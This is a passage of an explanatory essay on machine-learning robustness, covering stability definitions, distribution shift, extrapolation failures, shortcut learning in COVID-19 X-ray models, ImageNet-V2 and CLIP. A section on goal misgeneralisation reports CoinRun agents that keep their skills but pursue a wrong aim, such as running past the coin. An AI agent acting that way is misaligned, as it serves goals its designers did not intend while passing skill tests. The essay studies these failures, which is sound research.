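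Any workable definition must therefore be weaker, and Hornischer considers two options. In the non-uniform version, each input needs some margin, but the margin may shrink near a boundary. The light has a margin of 0.1 m/s at 26.3 m/s, but only 0.001 m/s at 26.201 m/s. This definition permits useful behaviour but is too weak. If a network's score varies continuously with the input and the program reports a stop sign whenever the score exceeds 0.9, every such report has some margin, however badly the network was trained. A margin smaller than the computer's precision also has no practical use.

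The probabilistic version requires the same behaviour on most inputs drawn at random around the given one, with closer inputs more likely to be drawn. Suppose the draws follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s, and the required share is 70%. The light would be on for 84% of the draws around 26.3 m/s, which passes, but for only 62% of those around 26.23 m/s, which fails. Hornischer considers this version the most promising and gives an example in which a useful behaviour passes everywhere, but that example has only two possible inputs. For the light, speeds within about 0.05 m/s above the threshold would still fail.

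In practice, engineers can measure how often a system is stable instead of requiring stability at every input. The dashboard light is unstable only within 0.1 m/s of its threshold, which is 0.8% of the range. The model with narrow bands is unstable over 100% of the range. The theorem rules out stability at every input, but it is no reason to treat these two results alike.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

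Local stability allows only one kind of change. Freiesleben and Grote build their advice to name what should stay stable (the target) and what varies (the modifier) into a general definition with two further parts. The domain is the set of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how much the target may move. With T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain and α for the tolerance, T is robust to M if

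d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α for every m in D

Here d measures how much the target changes, and do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier to m instead of observing that value. For local stability, the target is one prediction, the modifier is the input, the domain is all changes smaller than ε, and the tolerance is zero.

The same formula covers different kinds of claims. A hospital could take an X-ray model's error rate as the target and the make of X-ray machine as the modifier. A bank could take the explanation it gives for refusing a loan as the target and retraining the model as the modifier. The tolerance depends on the stakes, and Freiesleben and Grote would allow a model that supports clinical decisions much less leeway than one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

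Every change in the domain counts equally, so a model that fails on even one is not robust, however unlikely that change is. A model that fails only on images from one small clinic's X-ray machine may have a very low expected error, but it is not robust over a domain that includes that machine.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that i.i.d. generalisation, which is good performance on new data from the training distribution, is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. On their account, i.i.d. generalisation concerns performance in an environment that stays the same, while performance robustness concerns what happens when the environment changes. A model can do well in the original environment and badly in a changed one, as the stopping-distance model would on ice.

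They argue that generalisation is necessary for robustness because robustness is relative to how the model performs under training conditions. They add that a model that performs poorly under those conditions will most likely perform poorly elsewhere, so asking whether a model is robust is only worthwhile once it generalises well enough.

This is sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from their formula. A model that is wrong on 97% of runs in both summer and winter satisfies the formula with a tolerance of zero. Good initial performance is necessary for robustness to be useful, but their definition doesn't require it.

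A defender of the in-range definition can answer the other half of the argument in Freiesleben and Grote's terms. An unchanging environment still produces different runs each day. The defender can take the target to be the model's measured error rate, the modifier to be the sample of runs, and the domain to be all samples the training distribution could produce. In-range generalisation is then robustness to the choice of sample. Freiesleben and Grote themselves discuss robustness when training and deployment conditions are identical. They mention models whose test results do not carry over to a similar setting because the original sample was unrepresentative.

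A generalisation bound fits their formula only approximately, because the bound allows a small probability of exceptions and the formula allows none. The answer also shows only that in-range generalisation is one kind of robustness. A customer who is told that a model is robust, with no further detail, will probably expect it to cope with more than a new sample of the same data.

### Adapting the software definition

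Some researchers have tried to extend the IEEE definition, with its invalid inputs and stressful conditions, to learned models. In work on software testing, one adaptation measures the loss of correctness after a disturbance:

r = E(S) − E(δ(S))

S is the machine-learning system, E(S) is the probability that it gives the right output on future data, and δ(S) is the system after a disturbance to any part of it, such as its data, its training program or a software library. A smaller r means a more robust system. For the CIFAR-10 network under attack, r is 86 percentage points, or about 31 after adversarial training. A program that guessed among the ten classes at random would have an r of zero, the ideal result, so r means little without E(S).

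This version also changes what the IEEE definition is about. The formula can cover missing readings only if someone has specified that a fault report is the correct output for them. In that case, r combines the quality of the input checks and the predictions in one number.

*The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter, 2022) explicitly combines the two traditions, citing both the IEEE definition and the statistical idea of resistance to departures from the training distribution. It defines robustness risk as the risk that a system fails, or can't recover, when it receives invalid, noisy or OOD inputs. Including recovery is useful because most definitions for models leave it out. A four-legged robot that misses a step on a staircase has already made an error, but under this definition its robustness also depends on whether it regains its footing.

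This works well as a checklist of what can go wrong, but as a definition it obscures the distinction between invalid and unfamiliar inputs, which engineers need because the two require different checks and responses. Tan and colleagues list inputs that should be invalid as a type of OOD input, but the sensor code of −1 m/s was invalid and familiar, whereas 60 m/s is valid and unfamiliar.

Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, define robustness as stable performance across varied and unexpected environmental conditions. They treat it as a complement to generalisability and leave invalid inputs aside. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the target is clear but the domain is not, since nobody can list the unexpected conditions in advance. Tests can therefore cover only the conditions that someone expected.

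Pai takes the opposite approach and proposes to bring robustness back into the expected error. He argues that when a model fails on disturbed or abnormal inputs, the cause is an inadequate description of the ODD and of how often its inputs occur. Aviation engineers already treat a lack of robustness in ordinary software as a fault in the requirements. He would therefore include abnormal inputs in the ODD and divide the expected error R into two parts:

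R = R(robustness failures) + R(other generalisation failures)

This is close to in-range generalisation with a wider range, and its advantage is that engineers can use the same tests and statistics for both parts. Pai proposes it as future work and has not yet worked out how to measure the robustness part.

Like any average, though, the total can hide a concentrated failure. In Pai's example of a component that detects "No Entry" signs, the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of images. Suppose the camera lens is dirty on 2% of flights and the network then misses every sign, while on other flights it misses the sign in 8% of images. The total is

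0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.08 ≈ 0.098

or 9.8%, which is within the limit. But the component needs to detect the sign in at least six of twelve consecutive images, and a dirty lens spoils all twelve. It would miss the sign on at least 200 of every 10,000 flights, when the target is 2. Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent and requires the final tests to use realistic data. Tests on whole sequences, with enough dirty lenses among them, would expose the problem, but only if somebody had thought of dirty lenses when writing the ODD.

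### Standards and law

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international vocabulary for AI, defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". This is the systems-engineering sense, with an unlimited domain. No model could satisfy this definition if it were taken literally. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a universal domain generally makes little sense, because some deployment distribution will always make a model's performance drop. ISO/IEC 24029-2, a 2023 standard on using formal methods to assess neural networks, describes more specific properties, including stability, which concerns whether the output stays the same while the input varies over a stated domain.

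Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and the article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. This is again the systems-engineering sense, since a backup can keep a car working without improving its model. In-range generalisation fits better under accuracy, and the article covers adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

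In aviation, the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been drafting ED-324, a joint standard for machine learning. Pai, whose work has informed the committees, described their work in 2025 as in progress and unpublished. EASA's 2024 guidance separates the senses of robustness more clearly than the AI Act does. It has one objective for the trained model's stability and another for the model's robustness in adverse conditions, in addition to the guidance's objectives on generalisation.

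### One component under every definition

Suppose the stopping-distance component rejects every missing, mistyped or impossible reading and passes the others to the model with narrow bands. The model is wrong on 1% of dry-road runs between 5 and 30 m/s. At 60 m/s it predicts 150 m, but the car needs 262 m. The engineer will accept an error rate of 2%.

| Definition | What varies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
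| IEEE, invalid inputs | Missing, mistyped and impossible readings | Robust |
| In-range generalisation | New dry-road runs from 5 to 30 m/s | Robust |
| Local stability | Any change below 0.1 m/s | Not robust at any speed |
| Loss of correctness, random noise | Random sensor errors of up to 0.05 m/s | Robust, with almost no loss |
| Loss of correctness, deliberate search | The worst sensor error of up to 0.05 m/s | Not robust, with a loss of 99 points |
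| Freiesleben and Grote | The places where the car drives | Robust for dry cities and motorways, but not if the test track is included |
| Tan and colleagues | Invalid, noisy and OOD inputs | Not robust, because of 60 m/s |
| Pai | Everything in the ODD, weighted by frequency | Robust if 60 m/s is rare or outside the ODD |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Any circumstances | Not robust |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Errors and faults in the system or its surroundings | Depends on the rest of the car |

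The two rows on loss of correctness use the same formula and the same maximum sensor error. Random errors rarely push a reading into one of the narrow bands, but a deliberate search always finds one. A maker who tested only with random noise could truthfully report that the component was robust to sensor errors of up to 0.05 m/s.

The failures also need different repairs. The engineer could use a simple form of smoothing, replacing each prediction with the average of the predictions within 0.1 m/s of the reading. The bands make up 1% of that interval, so they would lower the average by only 1%, or about 0.7 m at 30 m/s. Every prediction between 5 and 30 m/s would then be within a metre of the truth, and the model would be locally stable. Smoothing would not fix the prediction at 60 m/s, which would still be about 150 m.

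## Why the guarantee fails outside the training range

A million more runs between 5 and 30 m/s would not fix the prediction at 60 m/s, because one step in the argument for in-range generalisation does not hold outside that range.

The bounds show that a model's measured error is probably close to its expected error under the training distribution. The engineer then takes this expected error as the error that customers will see. No theorem supports this step, which assumes that the deployment distribution is the same as the training distribution. If the two differ, the bound is still correct for the training distribution, but it does not limit the error on customers' drives.

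Xu and Mannor's theorem assumes that new runs come from the training distribution. Such runs rarely fall in a cell of speeds without training examples, so an empty cell does little harm in their proof. But the argument breaks if the engineer extends the cells up to 70 m/s, because every cell above 30 m/s is empty and those cells may contain all the driving on a test track.

Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of runs up to 30 m/s and on every run above that. If a tenth of a customer's driving is above 30 m/s, the error rate in use is

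0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More training data of the same kind would measure the 1% more precisely and do nothing about the rest.

### Three kinds of shift

Let P(x, y) be the probability of meeting input x together with the correct output y. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability of y when the input is x, and P(x | y) is the probability of the input x given y. Researchers name each kind of distribution shift after the factor that changes.

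In covariate shift ("covariate" is a statistician's word for an input), P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. The test track is an example, because the speeds are new but stopping distance on a dry road still depends on speed in the same way. The car's move to a city centre is another.

In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same. This assumption suits cases where the output causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a test flags 90% of people who have a disease and 5% of people who don't, and half the people in the training data have it. About 95% of the people flagged in the training data are ill. In a population where 1% have the disease, only about 15% of those flagged are. Yet the overall error rate falls from 7.5% to about 5%, because the test is wrong less often on healthy people than on ill people, and nearly everyone is healthy.

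The third possibility is that P(y | x) itself changes, so that the same input now has a different correct output. Researchers call this concept shift, and *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls it posterior drift. On ice, μ may be only 0.1. A car travelling at 30 m/s, a speed in the training range, then needs 459 m to stop, but the model still predicts 65.5 m. After 65.5 m, the car would still be travelling at 27.8 m/s.

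The kind of shift depends partly on the model's inputs. If the model also received a reliable measurement of the road's grip, the relation between its inputs and the stopping distance would be the same in winter as in summer. Ice would then be a covariate shift, and the engineer could at least see that the grip readings were new.

### A bound for two distributions

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask what an engineer can still conclude when the distributions differ. One of their examples is a spam filter that learns from the emails of existing users and then serves a new user, who receives different emails. They call the training distribution the source and the deployment distribution the target. For models that give yes-or-no answers, they prove that

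target error ≤ source error + distance + λ

The source error is the model's expected error under the training distribution, which the earlier bounds and tests can limit. Any two models in the family disagree at some rate on training inputs and at some rate on deployment inputs. The distance is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair of models. The term λ is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family can achieve.

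The proof uses this best single model much as Bazinet and colleagues use their surrogate. The engineer's model can be wrong in deployment only where the best model is wrong or the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree in deployment exceeds the rate in training by at most the distance, and they can disagree on a training input only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these three facts gives the bound.

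For example, a dashboard light should come on when the stopping distance exceeds 50 m. The family consists of all possible speed thresholds, and the engineer has found the right one for a dry road, 26.2 m/s. Training speeds are spread evenly between 5 and 30 m/s. On ice, the right threshold would be 9.9 m/s.

| Deployment | Source error | Distance | λ | Bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
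| Dry road, a tenth of driving above 30 m/s | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| Dry test track, 40 to 60 m/s only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Ice, same speeds as in training | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 65% | 65% |

On the test track, the light is always right, because it should stay on above 26.2 m/s and does, even though the bound allows it to be wrong every time. A large distance therefore means that the source error is no longer a good guide to the target error, not that the model will fail. On ice, the distance is zero, but the light is wrong at every speed between 9.9 and 26.2 m/s. No single threshold suits both roads, and λ accounts for the whole error.

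Engineers can estimate the distance from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell inputs from the two distributions apart. If it succeeds easily, the distance is large. For the light, with 100,000 speeds from each source and 99% confidence, the allowance for chance adds about 0.07 to the bound. To estimate λ, however, engineers need correct answers from deployment, which they often lack. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case for their method. That may be reasonable for spam, on which users largely agree, but engineers cannot tell from the speeds alone that λ is not small on ice.

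They also prove a simpler bound with a separate term for the average difference between the old and new correct answers. Tian labels the terms of a similar bound "covariate shift" and "posterior drift", which makes it easy to read. But its distance measure counts every difference between the two distributions, including differences that could never cause a model in the family to make a mistake, and nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample.

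### The stopping-distance model above 30 m/s

A particular model's behavior can often be described more precisely than by the bound alone. Many neural networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units), each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The graph of such a network's output against speed is made of connected straight line segments.

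This does little harm inside the training range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) estimate that the largest error on a straight piece of width h is about h²/8 times the second derivative of the true curve. If the pieces of the stopping-distance model are 5 m/s wide and meet at points on the true curve, the model's error is never more than 0.46 m. But the last piece has no far endpoint to keep it close to the curve, so this limit does not apply to it.

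In a favourable case, the model is exactly right up to 30 m/s and then continues in a straight line at the true curve's slope there. At 30 m/s that slope, v/(μg), is 4.37 m for each extra metre per second. The true curve keeps getting steeper, so at higher speeds the prediction falls short by (v − 30)²/(2μg).

| Speed | Predicted distance | True distance | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 m/s | 87.4 m | 89.2 m | 1.8 m |
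| 40 m/s | 109.2 m | 116.5 m | 7.3 m |
| 50 m/s | 152.9 m | 182.0 m | 29.1 m |
| 60 m/s | 196.6 m | 262.1 m | 65.5 m |

The error doesn't exceed 1 m until 33.7 m/s, so the model is still useful just beyond its data. At 60 m/s, the prediction is too short by the full stopping distance from 30 m/s. A driver at that speed who trusted the prediction and braked 196.6 m before a wall would hit it at 30 m/s.

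Any network with finitely many straight pieces must eventually continue in a straight line, though in principle this could happen far from the data. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) shows that it happens soon, and proves this for an idealised, infinitely wide network with two layers. In experiments with ordinary networks, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along each direction outside the training range. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, and stopping distance is a quadratic function.

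Smoother units do not necessarily help. Rocha and colleagues found that a network of GELUs, a common alternative to ReLUs, diverged on both sides of the data, even though a single GELU goes to zero for large negative inputs and becomes a straight line only for large positive ones.

Straight-line extrapolation works when the true relationship is linear, and Xu and colleagues found that networks could extrapolate linear functions well when the training data were varied enough. The engineer could use this by giving the network v² instead of v, because stopping distance is proportional to v². But this requires knowing the physics already, and it would not help the network predict stopping distances on ice.

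### Functions that agree only on the training data

The straight line is one of infinitely many continuations. For any number c, the function

f(v) = v²/(2μg) + c · max(0, v − 30)²

gives exactly the right distance at every speed up to 30 m/s, because the second term is zero there. At 60 m/s, it gives 262 m if c is 0, 82 m if c is −0.2 and 352 m if c is 0.1. The straight line corresponds to a c of about −0.073. All these functions have the same loss on every possible training set, so the runs can't settle the choice between them. The family of models and the training procedure settle it instead, and a network of ReLUs ends up near −0.073 whatever the truth is.

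This problem is usually called underspecification, as in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A held-out test doesn't solve it if the test runs use the same speeds as the training runs, because all the candidates pass. Someone has to supply further information, such as the formula or a few runs at 60 m/s.

When there are many inputs, the alternative functions may rely on different ones. Some may rely on a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data for an incidental reason. Freiesleben and Grote cite a pneumonia model that relied on details such as hooks at the edges of X-ray images. Xu and colleagues give the example of an image collection in which camels appear only in deserts. A model that recognises sand will do well on new pictures from the same collection, so the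 in-range guarantee will hold. This model and one that recognises the camel itself will give different answers only on combinations missing from the data, such as a camel on grass.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of the training sets took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any difference between the sources, medical or not, would then separate the classes perfectly.

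They built a dataset of this kind, with 408 positive X-rays, mostly cropped from figures in scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. A second dataset had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays, all from the region of Valencia in Spain. They trained the same type of network on each dataset, then tested each network on held-out images from its own dataset and on images from the other.

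DeGrave and colleagues measured each model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each model reached more than 0.99 on held-out images from its own dataset, but the AUCs on the other dataset were 0.70 and 0.76. Training on the Valencia data did not prevent this drop, although those data had seemed safer because they came from one region.

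The drop could have come from a change in the relation between input and output. Images in publications are likely to show visible signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient may have a normal X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19. The drop remained, and it also occurred with simpler models.

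To find the shortcuts, the researchers used methods that highlight the influential parts of an image. The lungs sometimes stood out, but so did the image edges and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The researchers then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative image. The model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to roughly even, a far bigger change than swapping random patches of the same size usually produced. This is direct evidence that the model relied on the letters, although the published figures are for individual images.

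Testing at another hospital does not expose every shortcut. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and this ability carried over between the datasets. If either was correlated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, it would raise the score in both tests. The AUCs of 0.70 and 0.76 may therefore still overstate how much the models had learned about the disease.

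In a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said such models were probably used rarely or never in clinical practice, so the episode is better evidence about testing than about harm to patients. Later work has looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone builds a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that can each detect only one kind of incidental difference, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an open dataset that computer scientists assembled, and none in three datasets that medical professionals curated. One of those three was the source of the positive Valencia images, which suggests that the problem there came from combining it with another hospital's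 negatives. More images would not necessarily have helped, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Accuracy can also drop when nobody has changed anything on purpose. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a new test set from the same distribution as the original. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded in a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The new set, now known as ImageNet-V2, contains 10,000 pictures.

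Every model did worse on the remade test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. On a similar remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, with 2,000 pictures, the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop in accuracy. The first was chance, but a sample of 10,000 gives a margin of error of only about one point either way, too small to explain the drop. The second was that researchers had been choosing models by their scores on the original test set for almost a decade, which can make those scores too high. If this had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had been tuned the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 points on the new one.

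The remaining explanation was a difference between the distributions. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate pictures, the models regained almost exactly their original accuracy. Small choices about which pictures to keep had apparently made the new test set a little harder. Although these were ordinary photographs in familiar categories, the drop in accuracy was equal to about five years of progress.

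The numbers are for models from 2018 and earlier, so they do not show how accurate current models are. They still give reason to doubt the i.i.d. assumption. A team that tried to reproduce a distribution from its documentation failed, and a product's customers are even less likely to supply inputs that match the training distribution, because they are not trying to.

### Confidence far from the data

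A wrong answer is less dangerous if it comes with a warning, and a classifier's confidence seems to offer one. The classifier computes a score for each class, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total to get percentages. The highest percentage is its confidence.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that this confidence can be badly misleading. When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network eventually reaches its last straight piece, where the scores grow at constant but different rates. The gap between the highest score and the others then grows without limit, so the confidence approaches 100%. The proof requires only that no two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes, a condition that is hard to imagine failing in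 a normally trained network.

Suppose a network controls the dashboard light, and its score for "on" exceeds its score for "off" by 0.5 × (v − 26.2), where v is the speed in m/s. Its confidence that the light should be on is 87% at 30 m/s, 99.9% at 40 m/s and 99.999995% at 60 m/s, though the training data has no runs at the two higher speeds. On a dry road, the light happens to be right at those speeds. But the confidence depends only on how far the speed is from the 26.2 m/s threshold, so on ice at 20 m/s, the network's confidence that the car could stop within 50 m would be 96%, when the car needs 204 m.

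Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. For images, there is evidence of the opposite tendency. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred faces, sketches of ImageNet objects and skin images from another country. They measured unfamiliarity by training a small classifier to tell the test inputs from the training inputs, much as Ben-David and colleagues do. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs drifted towards a constant.

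This constant was close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For a classifier with ten equally common classes, that prediction is 10% for each class, so the classifier becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Kang and colleagues trace the effect to the network's later layers. Familiar inputs produce strong signals in these layers because training has tuned the weights to them. Unfamiliar inputs match the weights less well, so the signals shrink from layer to layer and the output depends more on constants built into the network.

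Adversarial examples were an exception and moved the outputs further from the constant. Speckled noise in photographs of faces did the same to a network that estimated age, which gave higher ages, perhaps because it treated rough texture as wrinkles. For the one text dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, and the model's confidence on those reviews would probably have been low anyway. The drift is also an average tendency, so it does not rule out confident errors on single inputs.

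A constant prediction isn't always safe either. The finding concerns models with many inputs, so the stopping-distance model would probably not drift toward a constant. If it did, it would predict about 26 m at 60 m/s, the same average it learned for the sensor code −1. That would be a much worse prediction than the straight line's 197 m.

Another common sign of uncertainty is disagreement among several separately trained networks, called an ensemble. Rocha and colleagues tested ensembles in 2026 on a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from the centre. A model that recovers the exact rule can answer 56.3% of the distant test questions from the training data alone. On those questions, the ensembles gave wrong answers with high confidence. The stopping-distance example suggests why this can happen. If the slopes of ten networks differ by 0.1 at 30 m/s, their predictions at 60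 m/s differ by only about 3 m, but all are roughly 65 m short.

### Capable agents with the wrong aim

At 60 m/s, the stopping-distance model no longer predicts well. Models that choose actions can fail in another way. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that depends on what happens. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two failures in unfamiliar environments. In a capability failure, the agent fails to act sensibly, for example by getting stuck. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the aim it was rewarded for.

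The main experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the 100,000 training levels, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour and the same reward. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

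In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and counted the coins. Over 50,000 test levels, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13%. A crude program that only moved right, with or without a jump, got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In at least one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

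Since an agent has no stated aim apart from its reward, "the wrong aim" needs a definition. Langosco and colleagues ask whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed set of reactions with no aim. They constructed paths of each type in a small grid world. Their method gave a 99.99% probability that a path to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and a 7% probability for a path that wandered at random after a changed start. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

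Even in CoinRun, the agent's behaviour fitted two possible aims, going right and going to the end wall. To tell these apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent carried on through it in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so training had produced two different substitutes for the coin in the same agent, going right and reaching the wall.

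Sometimes the training data do not determine which goal is right. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about colour or shape, and the training reward was consistent with either goal.

This is another case of underspecification, but the consequences may be worse than those of a wrong prediction. An agent that gets stuck can cause an accident, but one that remains competent can do a great deal in pursuit of the wrong goal, and tests of its skill will not reveal the problem. This can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, as it was in CoinRun.

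More varied training helped considerably. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary method, which needs no rewards from the new levels. The method proposed two possible aims, a person picked the right one from a pair of pictures, and the retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Varying the levels required the developers to know in advance that the coin's position mattered, while the proprietary method required the agent to have access to the new levels before the final test.

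## Whether very broad training removes the limit

The stopping-distance model fails at 60 m/s because its training data contains no runs that fast. A large language model has learned from a great deal of the world's text, including physics textbooks, so it can apply the formula and answer 262 m without data from any braking runs. Perhaps unfamiliar inputs are mainly a problem for narrowly trained models, and broad enough training removes the problem.

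One argument that very broad training removes the limit is that a model trained on much of the world's text and images will rarely meet anything unfamiliar. Another is that the model can combine what it has learned. For example, a model trained on drawings of cats and photographs of dogs might recognise a drawing of a dog. A thousand objects in a hundred styles make 100,000 combinations, and a model that learned objects and styles separately might need examples of only a few of them.

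Combining works if the parts don't affect each other in ways missing from the data. Suppose that runs at 6 m/s in 4 mm of water need 1.75 times the dry stopping distance. A model that multiplies the dry distance at 28 m/s by 1.75 predicts 100 m. This is correct if the tyres grip equally well at both speeds. But at high speed the tyres may ride up on the water, and if μ fell to 0.1, the car would need 400 m. Models provably generalise to new combinations under one such condition, called interaction asymmetry, according to work listed by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The condition is that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts.

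The opposing view is that broad training moves the boundary of the training range without changing what happens beyond it. If the engineer added runs up to 60 m/s, a network that continues in a straight line would be correct at 60 m/s and 65.5 m short at 90 m/s, the same error it used to make at 60 m/s. On this view, large models would seem robust only because testers seldom find inputs outside the models' training range.

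Both views predict good results on most inputs. Their predictions differ for kinds of input missing from the training data, so the natural test is to remove one kind of input from a broad training set and measure how much the model's performance drops.

### CLIP and train-test similarity

Researchers have done this with CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned by matching 400 million pictures to their captions. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and chooses the best match, so it needs no training on a particular list of categories.

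CLIP did unusually well on test sets that differ from ImageNet in style, such as ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of objects from the ImageNet categories. A network trained on ImageNet that labels 68% of ImageNet photographs correctly would be expected to label only about 14% of the sketches correctly. CLIP scored 63.4% on the photographs and 42.3% on the sketches. Its accuracy fell by about 7 points on ImageNet-V2, the remade test set on which older models lost 11 to 14.

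But the web contains many drawings, so CLIP may have trained on similar sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, examined LAION-400M, an open collection of captioned web pictures that others had used to train a version of CLIP. It contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. The LAION-trained model correctly labelled up to 69% of the sketches with near-duplicates, but only 35% of those without a similar training picture.

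The researchers then deleted the close matches and retrained. They started with about 201 million pictures, which were LAION without its many near-repeats plus the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION picture that was more similar than that. This removed 8.3 million pictures and left a collection that was, by their measure, as unlike the sketches as ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, still about 30 points above the accuracy expected from ImageNet training. Deleting the close matches to six test sets at once lowered accuracy on the sketches only a little further, to 44.1%.

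The deletions left many drawings in the training data, so this is weaker evidence for broad training than it looks. If the test set had a sketch of a dog, the deletions removed similar sketches of dogs but left sketches of cats, so the model could still learn what drawings look like.

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore tried to remove every drawing, painting and other rendition (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and used most of them to train classifiers that separate photographs from renditions. According to these classifiers, at least 6.4% of the pictures left after the earlier study's deletions were renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million photographs and compared it with versions trained on the same number of pictures of mixed kinds. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs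 with renditions.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million photographs | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random LAION pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When trained on photographs but no renditions, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. Its accuracy on most rendition test sets was about 0.4 times that of a model trained on random pictures, and this ratio hardly changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million pictures.

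The model still learned something about drawings from the photographs, since random guessing among hundreds of categories would score below 1%. A model trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. However, the classifier that selected the photographs was right about 98% of the time, so as many as a million of the 57 million pictures may not have been photographs, and these may have contributed to the 17.8% score.

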